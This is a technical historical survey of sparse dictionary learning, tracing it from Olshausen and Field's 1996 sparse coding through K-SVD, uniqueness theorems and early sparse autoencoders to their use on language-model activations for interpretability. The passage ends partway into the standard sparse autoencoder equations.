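# Academic precedents for sparse dictionary learning of neural network features

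## The question and the terms it needs

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing data as sums of a few reusable parts. The data are a large set of vectors, such as the pixels of image patches or the internal states of a neural network. The methods search for a collection of component vectors such that each data vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Neuroscientists studying vision developed an influential version in the 1990s. Since 2022, researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, have used these methods to break the internal states of language models into components.

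Two teams made the use of sparse dictionary learning on neural networks widely known in 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that they could split a small language model's internal state into components that were easier to interpret than its neurons. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in *Towards Monosemanticity* for a single-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Both teams used a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input through a code made mostly of zeros.

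But *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), a workshop paper by Yun, Chen and colleagues, had already applied dictionary learning to BERT, a 12-layer transformer. It described BERT's internal vectors as a "linear superposition" of learned components, which it called transformer factors. One of its four authors, Bruno Olshausen, had helped found the field 25 years earlier. So what did the 2023 papers add?

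The answer depends on what one counts as new and on terms that several fields define somewhat differently. It does not depend on whether sparse autoencoders are useful, which is still disputed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, review two large evaluations from 2025 in which the method failed to beat simple baselines at detecting known concepts or steering a model towards them. They argue that its strength is finding concepts that nobody had specified beforehand.

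### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. One such vector runs through the network, and researchers call it the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, one of the models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, and 768 in the version of BERT that Yun and colleagues used.

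A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most of the work discussed here assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and warns that the assumption "isn't a trivial claim". If the assumption holds, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

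Features often share neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share, and found that it responded to whiskers and eyes in cats and to shiny fronts in cars.

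Superposition is one proposed explanation. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, so a network could represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlapped slightly. Elhage and colleagues built a small model with five features and two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored additional features at overlapping angles. With overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

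Polysemanticity, which is observed in a single neuron, is easily confused with superposition, which is a hypothesis about how many features the whole space holds. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which polysemanticity occurs without superposition. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

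The word "superposition" also has two meanings. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes an image as a "linear superposition" of basis functions, meaning a weighted sum, as in physics. Yun and colleagues use the phrase in the same way. The newer meaning requires more features than dimensions, so a weighted sum of three perpendicular vectors in three-dimensional space is a superposition only in the older sense. The title of Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper, taken alone, is therefore poor evidence about who first proposed that networks hold more features than dimensions. From here on, "superposition" on its own has the newer meaning.

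### One model under several notations

Nearly all of the work at issue starts from the same equation. Write $x$ for a data vector, for instance the activations at one token. Then

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset (the bias), the $d_i$ are $m$ fixed vectors, the $a_i$ are weights that change from one input to the next, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever error remains. The further requirement is that for any given $x$ nearly all the weights are zero.

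Each vector $d_i$ is an atom, and the set of atoms is the dictionary. The list of weights for one input is its sparse code. Yun and colleagues give an example from earlier research on word embeddings, in which the vector for "apple" splits into a "mobile&IT" atom with weight 0.22, a "fruit" atom with weight 0.16, smaller amounts of "organism" and "dessert", and a remainder. The algorithm returns only vectors and weights, and people choose the labels by interpreting the atoms.

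The notation shifts enough from paper to paper to hide the resemblance:

| Work | Data vector | Atom | Weight | Departures from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | image patch | basis function, $\phi_i$ | $a_i$ | no bias |
| Yun and colleagues | BERT activations | transformer factor, $\Phi_{:,c}$ | $\alpha_c$ | no bias; weights never negative |
| Cunningham and colleagues | language-model activations | dictionary feature, $f_i$ | $c_i$ | no bias in the sum; weights never negative |
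| Bricken and colleagues | language-model activations | feature direction, $d_i$ | $f_i(x)$ | weights never negative |

The symbol $f_i$ is an atom in one of the 2023 papers and a weight in the other, but these equations have a common origin. Bricken and colleagues say their decomposition is "not new", and Cunningham and colleagues call their task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, for which they cite Olshausen and Field.

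Sparse inference finds the code of one input when the dictionary is fixed. Dictionary learning, which neuroscientists call sparse coding, learns the dictionary and the codes together from data. Most older algorithms alternate between solving for the codes and adjusting the dictionary's atoms. A sparse autoencoder computes each code in a single pass through its hidden layer, and the output weights of that layer serve as the dictionary.

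### Why the weights have to be sparse

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the data has dimensions, and undercomplete if it has fewer. Superposition calls for an overcomplete dictionary because there are supposed to be more features than dimensions. This creates a difficulty, which a small example shows.

If we ignore the bias and the error, the vector (3, 4) can be written in infinitely many ways as a weighted sum of the three length-one atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), because there are two equations and three unknowns. The weights 3, 4 and 0 work, as do 0, 0 and 5, and so do 3 − 0.6*t*, 4 − 0.8*t* and *t* for any number *t*. The usual way to choose among them is to minimize the sum of squared weights, which gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and uses every atom. Choosing the fewest nonzero weights gives 0, 0 and 5.

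A short proof shows that this sort of answer can be unique. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) defines the spark of a dictionary as the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes give the same vector, the atoms weighted by the difference between the codes sum to zero, so the difference must have at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. The two codes together therefore have at least that many nonzero weights, and if one has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more. In the example the spark is 3, so a code with one nonzero weight is sparser than any other code for the same vector. With randomly drawn atoms in 512 dimensions the spark is 513, so the same is true of any code with 256 or fewer nonzero weights.

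Finding that code is another matter. Trying every subset of atoms takes exponential time, and the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. The usual way round is the L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. One then minimises

$$\Big\|x - b - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

where a larger $\lambda$ buys more zeros at the price of a worse reconstruction. With the dictionary fixed this is a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably. In the example the absolute weights sum to 7 for the first answer, 6 for the least-squares one and 5 for the sparse one, so the penalty points the right way. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that this is no accident: if the atoms do not overlap too much and a sufficiently sparse exact solution exists, minimising the L1 sum among exact solutions finds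 it. The atoms also need a limit on their length, since otherwise an algorithm could shrink the penalty by making the atoms longer and the weights smaller.

Olshausen and Field were already using an L1 penalty in 1996, when they tried the absolute value as one of three sparseness costs and got similar results with each. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) discusses the overcomplete case at length. It points out that although the reconstruction is a weighted sum of atoms, the code is not a linear function of the input, because overlapping atoms compete and only those needed to reconstruct a given input become active.

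The uniqueness theorem offers only limited support for work on language models, because it assumes a known dictionary and an exact fit, and someone studying a language model has neither. A learning algorithm will return atoms whether or not the network uses them in its computation. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Evidence that a network uses the atoms should therefore be counted separately when assessing what a paper contributed.

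### What a paper can be first at

The paper people associate with an idea may be the first to supply an algorithm for it rather than the first to propose it. Olshausen and Field presented their 1996 letter as an investigation of an existing proposal about sparseness in vision, citing papers that Field had published in 1987 and 1994. The letter contributed an algorithm that learned a full dictionary from natural images.

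Applying a known algorithm to a new type of network is another kind of step, as when Yun and colleagues moved from fixed word embeddings to the activations of a transformer. Such a step may need little new mathematics, but it can still matter a good deal because the method is not guaranteed to find anything sensible in the new network.

Convincing evidence is the hardest of the five to assign a date to, since it depends on what a reasonable sceptic would demand. Elhage and colleagues are unusually clear that they claim only to provide such evidence. They write that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and their contribution is a direct demonstration that it occurs in a network whose true features they know because they put them there.

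The last factor is scale, which is simple to measure. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons. They also found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret, so in this work scale affected the findings as well as the engineering.

All five questions are about priority, meaning who did something first. Credit concerns whom later papers name and for what, so it can differ from priority. A paper may cite an earlier one for its algorithm without mentioning its results, and a team may be first without anyone building on its work. Cunningham and colleagues cite the BERT paper and call their approach similar to it, so the puzzle of 2021 and 2023 is not simply that a predecessor was overlooked. Priority also doesn't establish influence. *Zoom In*, which used the word "superposition"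 in its newer sense in March 2020, thanks Olshausen among many others for comments and support. This shows contact between the two lines of research, but not what either contributed to the other.

In the list below, dates up to 2018 are those of formal publication, and later dates are those of first public posting. Some of the works up to 2018 circulated earlier as preprints, and *Nature* received the 1996 letter in November 1995, seven months before printing it.

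- June 1996: Olshausen and Field, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*
- December 1997: Olshausen and Field, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*
- 1999: Engan, Aase and Husøy, *Method of optimal directions for frame design*
- 2006: Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, *K-SVD*
- 2006: Lee and colleagues, *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*
- 2011: Coates and Ng, on sparse codes for images
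- 2014: Makhzani and Frey, *k-Sparse Autoencoders*
- 2015: Faruqui and colleagues, *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*
- 2018: Arora and colleagues, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses*
- 2018: Subramanian and colleagues, *SPINE*
- October 2019: Zhang, Chen, Cheung and Olshausen, *Word Embedding Visualization via Dictionary Learning*
- March 2020: Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In*
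- March 2021: Yun and colleagues, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*
- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition*
- December 2022: Sharkey and colleagues, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*
- September 2023: Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*
- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity*
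- 2024: Templeton and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity*
- 2024: Gao and colleagues, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*

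## Sparse coding from Olshausen and Field to K-SVD

The 1996 letter is about simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. Each simple cell responds to one small region of the visual field, called its receptive field, and prefers edges or bars at a particular orientation and detail within a limited range of fineness. Physiologists call such receptive fields localised, oriented and band-pass. By 1996 several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images to try to produce receptive fields like these. According to Olshausen and Field, none had produced a set that had all three properties and could represent any image.

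Olshausen and Field were motivated by efficient coding, the idea that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy, which they took largely from the physiologist Horace Barlow. In their letter, they express the idea in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. The entropies of the individual weights in a code add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only if the weights are statistically independent. So if a code keeps all the information in the image, lowering the entropy of each weight pushes the weights towards independence. Barlow called this goal a minimum-entropy code. Of the many ways a weight can have low entropy, Olshausen and Field chose a distribution with a sharp peak at zero because they conjectured that a few descriptors out of a large set are enough for any given natural image.

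The established alternative was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Its components spread across the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the receptive field of any known cortical cell. The letter also shows that the method doesn't capture edges. Scrambling the phases of an image's frequency components destroys the edges but preserves the pairwise correlations between pixels, and principal component analysis returns components that look the same as those for the original image. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), argues more generally that pairwise statistics are not enough to describe many important forms of image structure.

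### The algorithm and what it found

In the notation used so far, with $x$ for an image patch, the cost is

$$E = \Big\|x - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

The first term penalizes lost information and the second penalizes spreading activity over many weights, while $\sigma$ only sets a scale. Besides the absolute value, Olshausen and Field tried $-e^{-u^2}$ and $\log(1+u^2)$ as $S(u)$, and they used the logarithm to learn the natural-image atoms shown in their letter.

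Learning alternates between two steps. With the atoms fixed, each weight follows a differential equation until it settles:

$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}S'(a_i/\sigma)$$

Here $b_i$ is the inner product of atom $i$ with the patch, and $C_{ij}$ is the inner product of atoms $i$ and $j$. A weight grows when its atom matches the patch and shrinks when other active atoms already account for the same pixels. The last term pulls the weight towards zero. In the second step, the codes stay fixed and each atom moves a little in the direction of the average reconstruction error, weighted by how active that atom was, so active atoms take on some of what the reconstruction was missing. The algorithm also adjusts the lengths of the atoms to keep the variance of every weight equal, which prevents it from lowering the sparsity penalty simply by making atoms longer and their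 weights smaller.

Olshausen and Field first tried this on artificial images built from known parts (single pixels, gratings, and overlapping wave patches called Gabor functions), and the algorithm recovered the parts. They then took ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels, filtered them, and trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 pixel patches. The atoms started as random noise. The algorithm updated them after every 100 patches, and they stabilized after about 400,000 patches.

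Nearly all the atoms ended up localised, oriented and selective for one scale. The entropy of a weight fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The atoms resembled simple cells in kind, but the measurements matched less closely. They were somewhat more narrowly tuned, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves against roughly 1.5 for simple cells, and less elongated, with a length-to-width ratio of 1.3 against roughly 2. The letter cites eight other papers with algorithms based on similar principles and acknowledges that all of them might produce similar results. It does not explain direction selectivity or the more complex cells further along the visual pathway.

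It is unclear whether this dictionary was overcomplete. It had 192 atoms, which is fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. But the filtering removed most of the finest detail, and only about half of the frequencies that fit into a patch kept more than 37% of their amplitude. Olshausen and Field call a code overcomplete if it has more elements than the input has meaningful dimensions, and the filtered patches may have had well under 192 of these. The letter doesn't give the number, so it is safest to say that it presented an algorithm that permits overcomplete dictionaries, without much emphasis on having learned one.

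The 1997 paper emphasized overcompleteness. Olshausen and Field suggested that competition between overlapping atoms might explain the weak non-linearities physiologists had observed in the responses of simple cells. They also used overcompleteness to predict how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes. It distinguished their method from its main relatives, principal component analysis and the newer independent component analysis, neither of which allows more atoms than input dimensions (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999).

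Dictionary size affects the types of atoms learned. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013), new types appeared beyond the familiar Gabor shapes as the dictionary approached ten times the input dimension, and the images then needed a smaller L1 sum for the same accuracy. The learned atoms therefore describe the data at one dictionary size, and a larger dictionary may not simply add new atoms to those in a smaller one.

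### Three atoms by hand

A dictionary with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), each of length one, can represent the input (2, 2) in more than one way. The first two atoms reproduce it with weights 2 and 2, giving an L1 penalty of 4. The third reproduces it alone with weight 2.83, giving a penalty of 2.83, so minimizing the penalty selects the third.

If we allow some error, we minimise half the squared error plus 0.5 times the L1 sum. For a single atom of length one, the best weight is the atom's inner product with the input, less the penalty, which gives 2.83 − 0.5 = 2.33. The reconstruction is then (1.65, 1.65), about 0.35 short of the input in each coordinate. The first two atoms stay at zero because each has an inner product of 0.35 with the remainder, which is less than the penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight. The right atom is selected, but its weight is too low. Any method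 with an L1 penalty shrinks weights in this way.

The same atoms show that the encoding in the 1997 paper is non-linear. If we again require exact reconstruction, the code with the lowest penalty is 2, 0, 0 for the input (2, 0) and 0, 2, 0 for (0, 2). The sum of these inputs, (2, 2), has the code 0, 0, 2.83, which uses neither of the first two atoms, so no fixed matrix could map all three inputs to their codes.

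### Later algorithms

Before 1996, signal-processing researchers were already working on the first step, sparse inference, mostly with dictionaries that were designed rather than learned. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm. It picks the atom whose inner product with the input is largest in absolute value, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. For (2, 2), it needs only the diagonal atom. It does worse on (2, 1), where it uses three atoms for a two-dimensional input. It first picks the diagonal atom, with weight 2.12, which leaves (0.5, −0.5), and then needs both other atoms, with weights 0.5 and −0.5, to represent this remainder.

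*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati and colleagues, 1993) fixes this by refitting all the weights after each choice, which keeps the remainder perpendicular to every atom chosen so far. For (2, 1), it stops after choosing two atoms.

Basis pursuit replaces the greedy search with an optimisation over all exact decompositions, choosing the one with the smallest L1 sum. For (2, 1), this gives weight 1 on the first atom and 1.41 on the diagonal one. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001, first published in 1998) solves this as a linear programme, which had 212,992 columns for a signal of 8,192 samples. Its version for noisy data trades squared error against the L1 sum, which is the same problem as Olshausen and Field's inference step with the absolute value as sparseness cost. Chen and colleagues credit the words "dictionary" and "atom" to Mallat and Zhang.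 They also warn that a signal's inner products with the atoms should not be confused with the weights needed to rebuild it. For (2, 2), the inner products are 2, 2 and 2.83, while the sparse code is 0, 0 and 2.83. A trained encoder, such as that of a sparse autoencoder, has to turn the inner products into the sparse code in a single pass.

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, came later, and it too solves only the inference problem. Its slower ancestor ISTA repeats two operations. It moves the weights a step down the gradient of the squared error, then pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and weights that would cross zero stop there. In symbols, with the atoms as the columns of $D$ and step size $t$,

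$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{shrink}_{\lambda t}\big(a + t\,D^{\top}(x - Da)\big)$$

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (FISTA), kept this step and added momentum, starting each step from a point a little beyond the current weights, in the direction of their last change. After k steps, the guaranteed error bound is proportional to 1/k² instead of 1/k. In the three-atom example, with input (2, 2), penalty 0.5, step size 0.5 and all weights starting at zero, ISTA's first step activates all three atoms, with weights 0.75, 0.75 and 1.16. ISTA then lowers the two unneeded weights by only 0.037 per step, so they reach zero at step 22, compared with step 11 for FISTA.

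For learning the dictionary itself, the method of optimal directions, by Engan, Aase and Husøy (1999), kept Olshausen and Field's alternation and made both halves faster. It finds the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit or a similar routine. With the data vectors as the columns of a matrix $Y$ and their codes as the columns of $X$, it then replaces the whole dictionary by the least-squares solution

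$$D = YX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$$

In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and colleagues explain that repeating Olshausen and Field's small gradient steps forever, with the codes held fixed, would produce exactly this matrix. The drawback is the matrix inversion, which Aharon and colleagues considered nearly impractical at reasonable sizes.

K-SVD, published in 2006, avoids that inversion by updating the atoms one at a time. It fixes a maximum number of nonzero weights per data vector and finds the codes with any pursuit method. Then, for each atom in turn, it

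1. collects the data vectors whose codes use that atom;
2. computes the error that would remain in those vectors if the atom were absent;
3. finds the single direction, with one weight per vector, that best fits this error, by a singular value decomposition (the SVD of the name);
4. installs that direction as the new atom and those weights as its new weights.

The first step leaves out every vector that doesn't use the atom, so zeros in the codes remain zeros. The K in K-SVD comes from K-means, the standard clustering algorithm. If each code may contain only one nonzero weight, which must equal 1, K-SVD becomes K-means. The atom updates never increase the error, but a proof of convergence would need the pursuit step to be perfect, and it isn't. In practice Aharon and colleagues also replaced rarely used atoms, and one of any pair that had become too similar, with the data vector that the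 dictionary represented worst.

The K-SVD paper's main test used synthetic signals built from a known dictionary of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions. Each of the 1,500 signals combined three atoms, with varying amounts of noise added. The score was the number of original atoms each algorithm recovered to within a tight tolerance. K-SVD recovered more than an older probabilistic method, though the gap narrowed when that method used a smaller dictionary and more iterations.

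### When the data determine the dictionary

A recovery test shows that an algorithm can find the right dictionary, but not whether that dictionary is the only right one. Mathematicians have made progress on this separate question of uniqueness. One can always reorder the atoms, or multiply an atom by a nonzero constant and divide its weights by the same constant, so "unique" means unique apart from these changes.

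Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each data vector is a noiseless combination of at most $k$ of $m$ atoms, and that no two such combinations give the same vector. Almost every dictionary meets the second condition if the data have at least $2k$ dimensions. They prove that, given enough suitably varied data, any dictionary of $m$ atoms that reproduces the data with at most $k$ atoms per vector must be the original, whichever algorithm found it.

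The argument is geometric. All data vectors built from the same $k$ atoms lie in the $k$-dimensional subspace that those atoms span. With enough vectors in each subspace, another dictionary can reproduce them all only if its atoms span the same subspaces. Subspaces that share atoms intersect in smaller subspaces, and repeated intersection eventually leaves single lines, each spanned by one atom.

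The theorem's sufficient number of examples is large. If the weights are drawn at random, $k+1$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ atoms are enough. For the K-SVD test, that is 4 × 19,600 = 78,400 signals, while Aharon and colleagues used 1,500. For the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, with 131,072 atoms, it is about 26 billion activation vectors even if only two atoms were ever active at once, and they trained on 8 billion. Fewer may be enough, as Hillar and Sommer report from experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at that scale.

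Real data are noisy, and nobody knows the true number of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) address both problems in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms grows only in proportion to it. If the learner assumes too many atoms, it still recovers part of the original dictionary. The size of that part depends on how many of the atom combinations needed for the proof include each atom. If each atom is in two of them, and the learner assumes 110 atoms when there are 100, it recovers at least 90 of the originals. They also describe a way to confirm that a particular solution is unique, but there is no known efficient way to do this in general.

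None of this shows that an algorithm will reach the solution. The joint problem of finding atoms and codes is not convex, and Hillar and Sommer leave convergence open. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) comes closer to practice by analysing a specific method, L1 minimisation, and studying when the true dictionary is a local minimum of its objective, and the only one. Much stronger results exist for complete dictionaries, but these have no more atoms than the data has dimensions, which rules out superposition. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) summarises work in which an efficient algorithm recovers $r$ atoms from roughly $r \log r$ samples, provided each code has at most on the order of $\sqrt{r}$ nonzero weights.

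For language models, the theorems help only if activations are sparse sums of fixed atoms, with enough variety and little enough noise. The theorems also suggest a test of these conditions. If two training runs fit the same activations equally well but learned quite different atoms, that would be evidence that some assumption has failed.

### Neurons as the code, neurons as the data

Interpretability research uses the same equation as neuroscience, but the neurons have a different role in it. In the 1996 letter, $x$ is an image and each weight $a_i$ stands for the activity of one neuron, so the neurons are the sparse code. For Yun and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, $x$ is the activity inside a network, which is dense and hard to interpret. They hope to find a sparse code underlying that activity, whose weights $a_i$ are not the activities of individual units in the network.

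Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with measurements of real cells, but interpretability researchers have no independent recording of a language model's "true" features. They must look for other evidence, such as the effects of altering a weight.

An atom learned from images is a picture in which anyone can see an edge, whereas an atom learned from activations is a list of several hundred numbers. Hillar and Sommer discuss the same difficulty in vision. If a random matrix compresses image patches to half their size before dictionary learning, the atoms look like noise. But averaging the original patches, weighted by how strongly each activates a given atom, recovers the familiar edge patterns. They conclude that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only criterion of success. Interpretability researchers likewise label an atom mainly by the inputs that activate it.

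The reversal was not entirely new when it reached transformers, because neuroscientists had already treated neural recordings as dense data with a sparse code behind them. Hillar and Sommer's theorems grew out of a proposal about communication between brain areas, in which a few long-range fibres carry a compressed mixture of a large sparse code, and the receiving area recovers the code by dictionary learning. Compressed sensing, the theory underlying this proposal, is also one of the sources of the superposition hypothesis. Hillar and Sommer also describe recordings from the rat hippocampus, where individual neurons respond to particular places. Each electrode picked up a blend of many neurons, and researchers had regarded the blended signal as largely uninformative about the animal's location. Dictionary learning split it into components that were each active in one place and together covered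 the whole environment. The difference from the transformer research is that these experimenters already knew that place-selective neurons existed.

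## Sparse autoencoders before language models

Iterative sparse inference must be run separately for each input, and again whenever dictionary learning changes the atoms. In *Efficient sparse coding algorithms* (2006), Lee, Battle and colleagues argued that this slow computation had held back sparse coding, and they developed a faster exact solver called feature-sign search. The L1 penalty makes the weights hard to solve for only while their signs are unknown. Feature-sign search guesses which weights are positive, negative or zero, which turns the absolute values into linear terms, so a formula gives the best weights for that guess. The algorithm then corrects its guess and repeats, and it provably reaches the optimum in a finite number of steps.

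Feature-sign search took 2.16 seconds to code 100 image patches with 512 atoms, while the solver of Chen and colleagues took 88.61 seconds. At feature-sign search's speed, a single pass over the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023 would take about five and a half years. Newer hardware would shorten this considerably, but training a dictionary takes many rounds of inference, and Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had up to 256 times as many atoms.

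### Training a function to produce the code

The alternative was to train an encoder, a function that maps each input directly to an approximate code. Inference then takes one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinearity. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) combined the two approaches in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, presented at the same conference as Lee and colleagues' paper. During training they still searched for the best code for each input, but they required it to stay close to the output of a linear encoder.

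Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, added the same requirement to Olshausen and Field's problem. With $f(x)$ for the encoder's output, their cost is

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|+\alpha\,\|a-f(x)\|^2$$

Their encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a bias, applies a smooth squashing function (tanh) and rescales each result. With $\alpha=0$, the encoder does not affect the codes, which leaves ordinary sparse coding. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the code must equal the encoder's output, and the model becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its hidden layer. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues pointed out both limits, so the relation between sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder was in print by December 2008. They used $\alpha=1$. They mention, without giving figures,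 that the autoencoder limit worked well with about as many atoms as input dimensions, but that the intermediate setting gave better features when the code was highly overcomplete. Language-model dictionaries are usually highly overcomplete.

The trained encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, but it was not very accurate. On small image patches, the variance of its error was about half that of the exact codes it was supposed to match. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues still got better object recognition from the approximate codes than from exact ones of similar sparsity. One possible reason is that exact codes can change abruptly when the input barely changes. In a test on video, the encoder's codes were more stable than exact codes from one frame to the next. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes the encoder term as a regulariser that favours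 codes a smooth function can compute.

In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) wanted codes closer to the optimum. They pointed out that a one-layer encoder has no way for one active atom to suppress another that would account for the same part of the input. This suppression is called explaining away. For example, if two atoms are similar edge detectors and the input contains an edge that matches one of them, the best code uses only that atom, but a one-layer encoder activates both.

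Their remedy was LISTA, or learned ISTA. ISTA repeats a fixed step in which active atoms inhibit their neighbours, and LISTA keeps the form of this step but learns its numbers:

$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{shrink}_\theta(Wx+Sa)$$

The matrix $W$ acts as the encoder, $S$ sets the inhibition between atoms, and $\theta$ contains the thresholds. Gregor and LeCun fixed the dictionary, computed optimal codes for many image patches with an exact method, and trained $W$, $S$ and $\theta$ to reproduce those codes in a set number of steps. With 400 atoms for 100-pixel patches, a one-layer encoder had a squared error of 4.82. One LISTA step reduced this to 2.45 and seven steps to 1.62, while FISTA needed 35 steps to match one step of LISTA. The practical benefit was smaller in a related experiment on handwritten digits, where the classification error was 2.65% with one-layer codes, 2.32% with ten learned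 steps and 2.15% with exact codes.

In 2011, Coates and Ng tested how much of sparse coding's success was due to the dictionary by pairing different dictionaries with different encoders in image classifiers. Patches picked at random from the training images worked about as well as learned atoms, so good classification is weak evidence that a method has found the right atoms. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of dictionary. A good encoder could simply take the inner product of the input with each atom, subtract a threshold and set negative results to zero.

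In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder with a billion connections on 10 million images. Their sparsity penalty applied to the pooled activity of small groups of units. One unit came to respond to human faces, even though the images were unlabelled. Le and colleagues were studying the autoencoder's own units, whereas later researchers would train an autoencoder to decompose another network's activations.

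### Sparsity on average and sparsity per input

In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2007), Lee, Ekanadham and Ng made hidden layers sparse by penalising units whose average activity over the training data strayed from a low target, rather than by using an L1 penalty. The first layer of their network learned edges, and the second learned contours and corners. The model was a stack of probabilistic networks, so it is a sparse autoencoder only in a loose sense, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), place it at the start of the sparse autoencoder lineage.

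A target for each unit's average activity doesn't make any particular code sparse. If the target is 5% of inputs, all the units could be active on the same 5% and inactive on the rest. Makhzani and Frey made this criticism in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014, first posted in 2013). They replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest hidden values for each input and sets the others to zero. Their encoder used the atoms as its weights (tied weights) and had no other nonlinearity.

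Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest hidden activations for each input. With 1,000 hidden units and $k=25$, a simple classifier on these activations had a 1.35% error rate on handwritten digits, compared with 1.60% for the best of the other unsupervised methods they tested. Lowering $k$ to 10 raised the error rate to 2.10%. A small $k$ also left many units "dead", because the few units selected early in training kept being selected and the others never received an update. Makhzani and Frey dealt with this by starting with a large $k$ and lowering it gradually.

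They also proved a condition under which the $k$ largest inner products identify the right atoms. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute inner product between any two atoms. The rule succeeds if $k\mu$ is at most half the ratio of the smallest active weight to the largest. With equal weights and $\mu = 0.1$, the condition holds for up to five active atoms. The condition is not necessary, and the rule often works when $k\mu$ is well above this bound.

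### The standard equations

In the notation used so far, with $W$ for the encoder's weights and $c$ for its biases, the L1 sparse autoencoder that became standard for language models is

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

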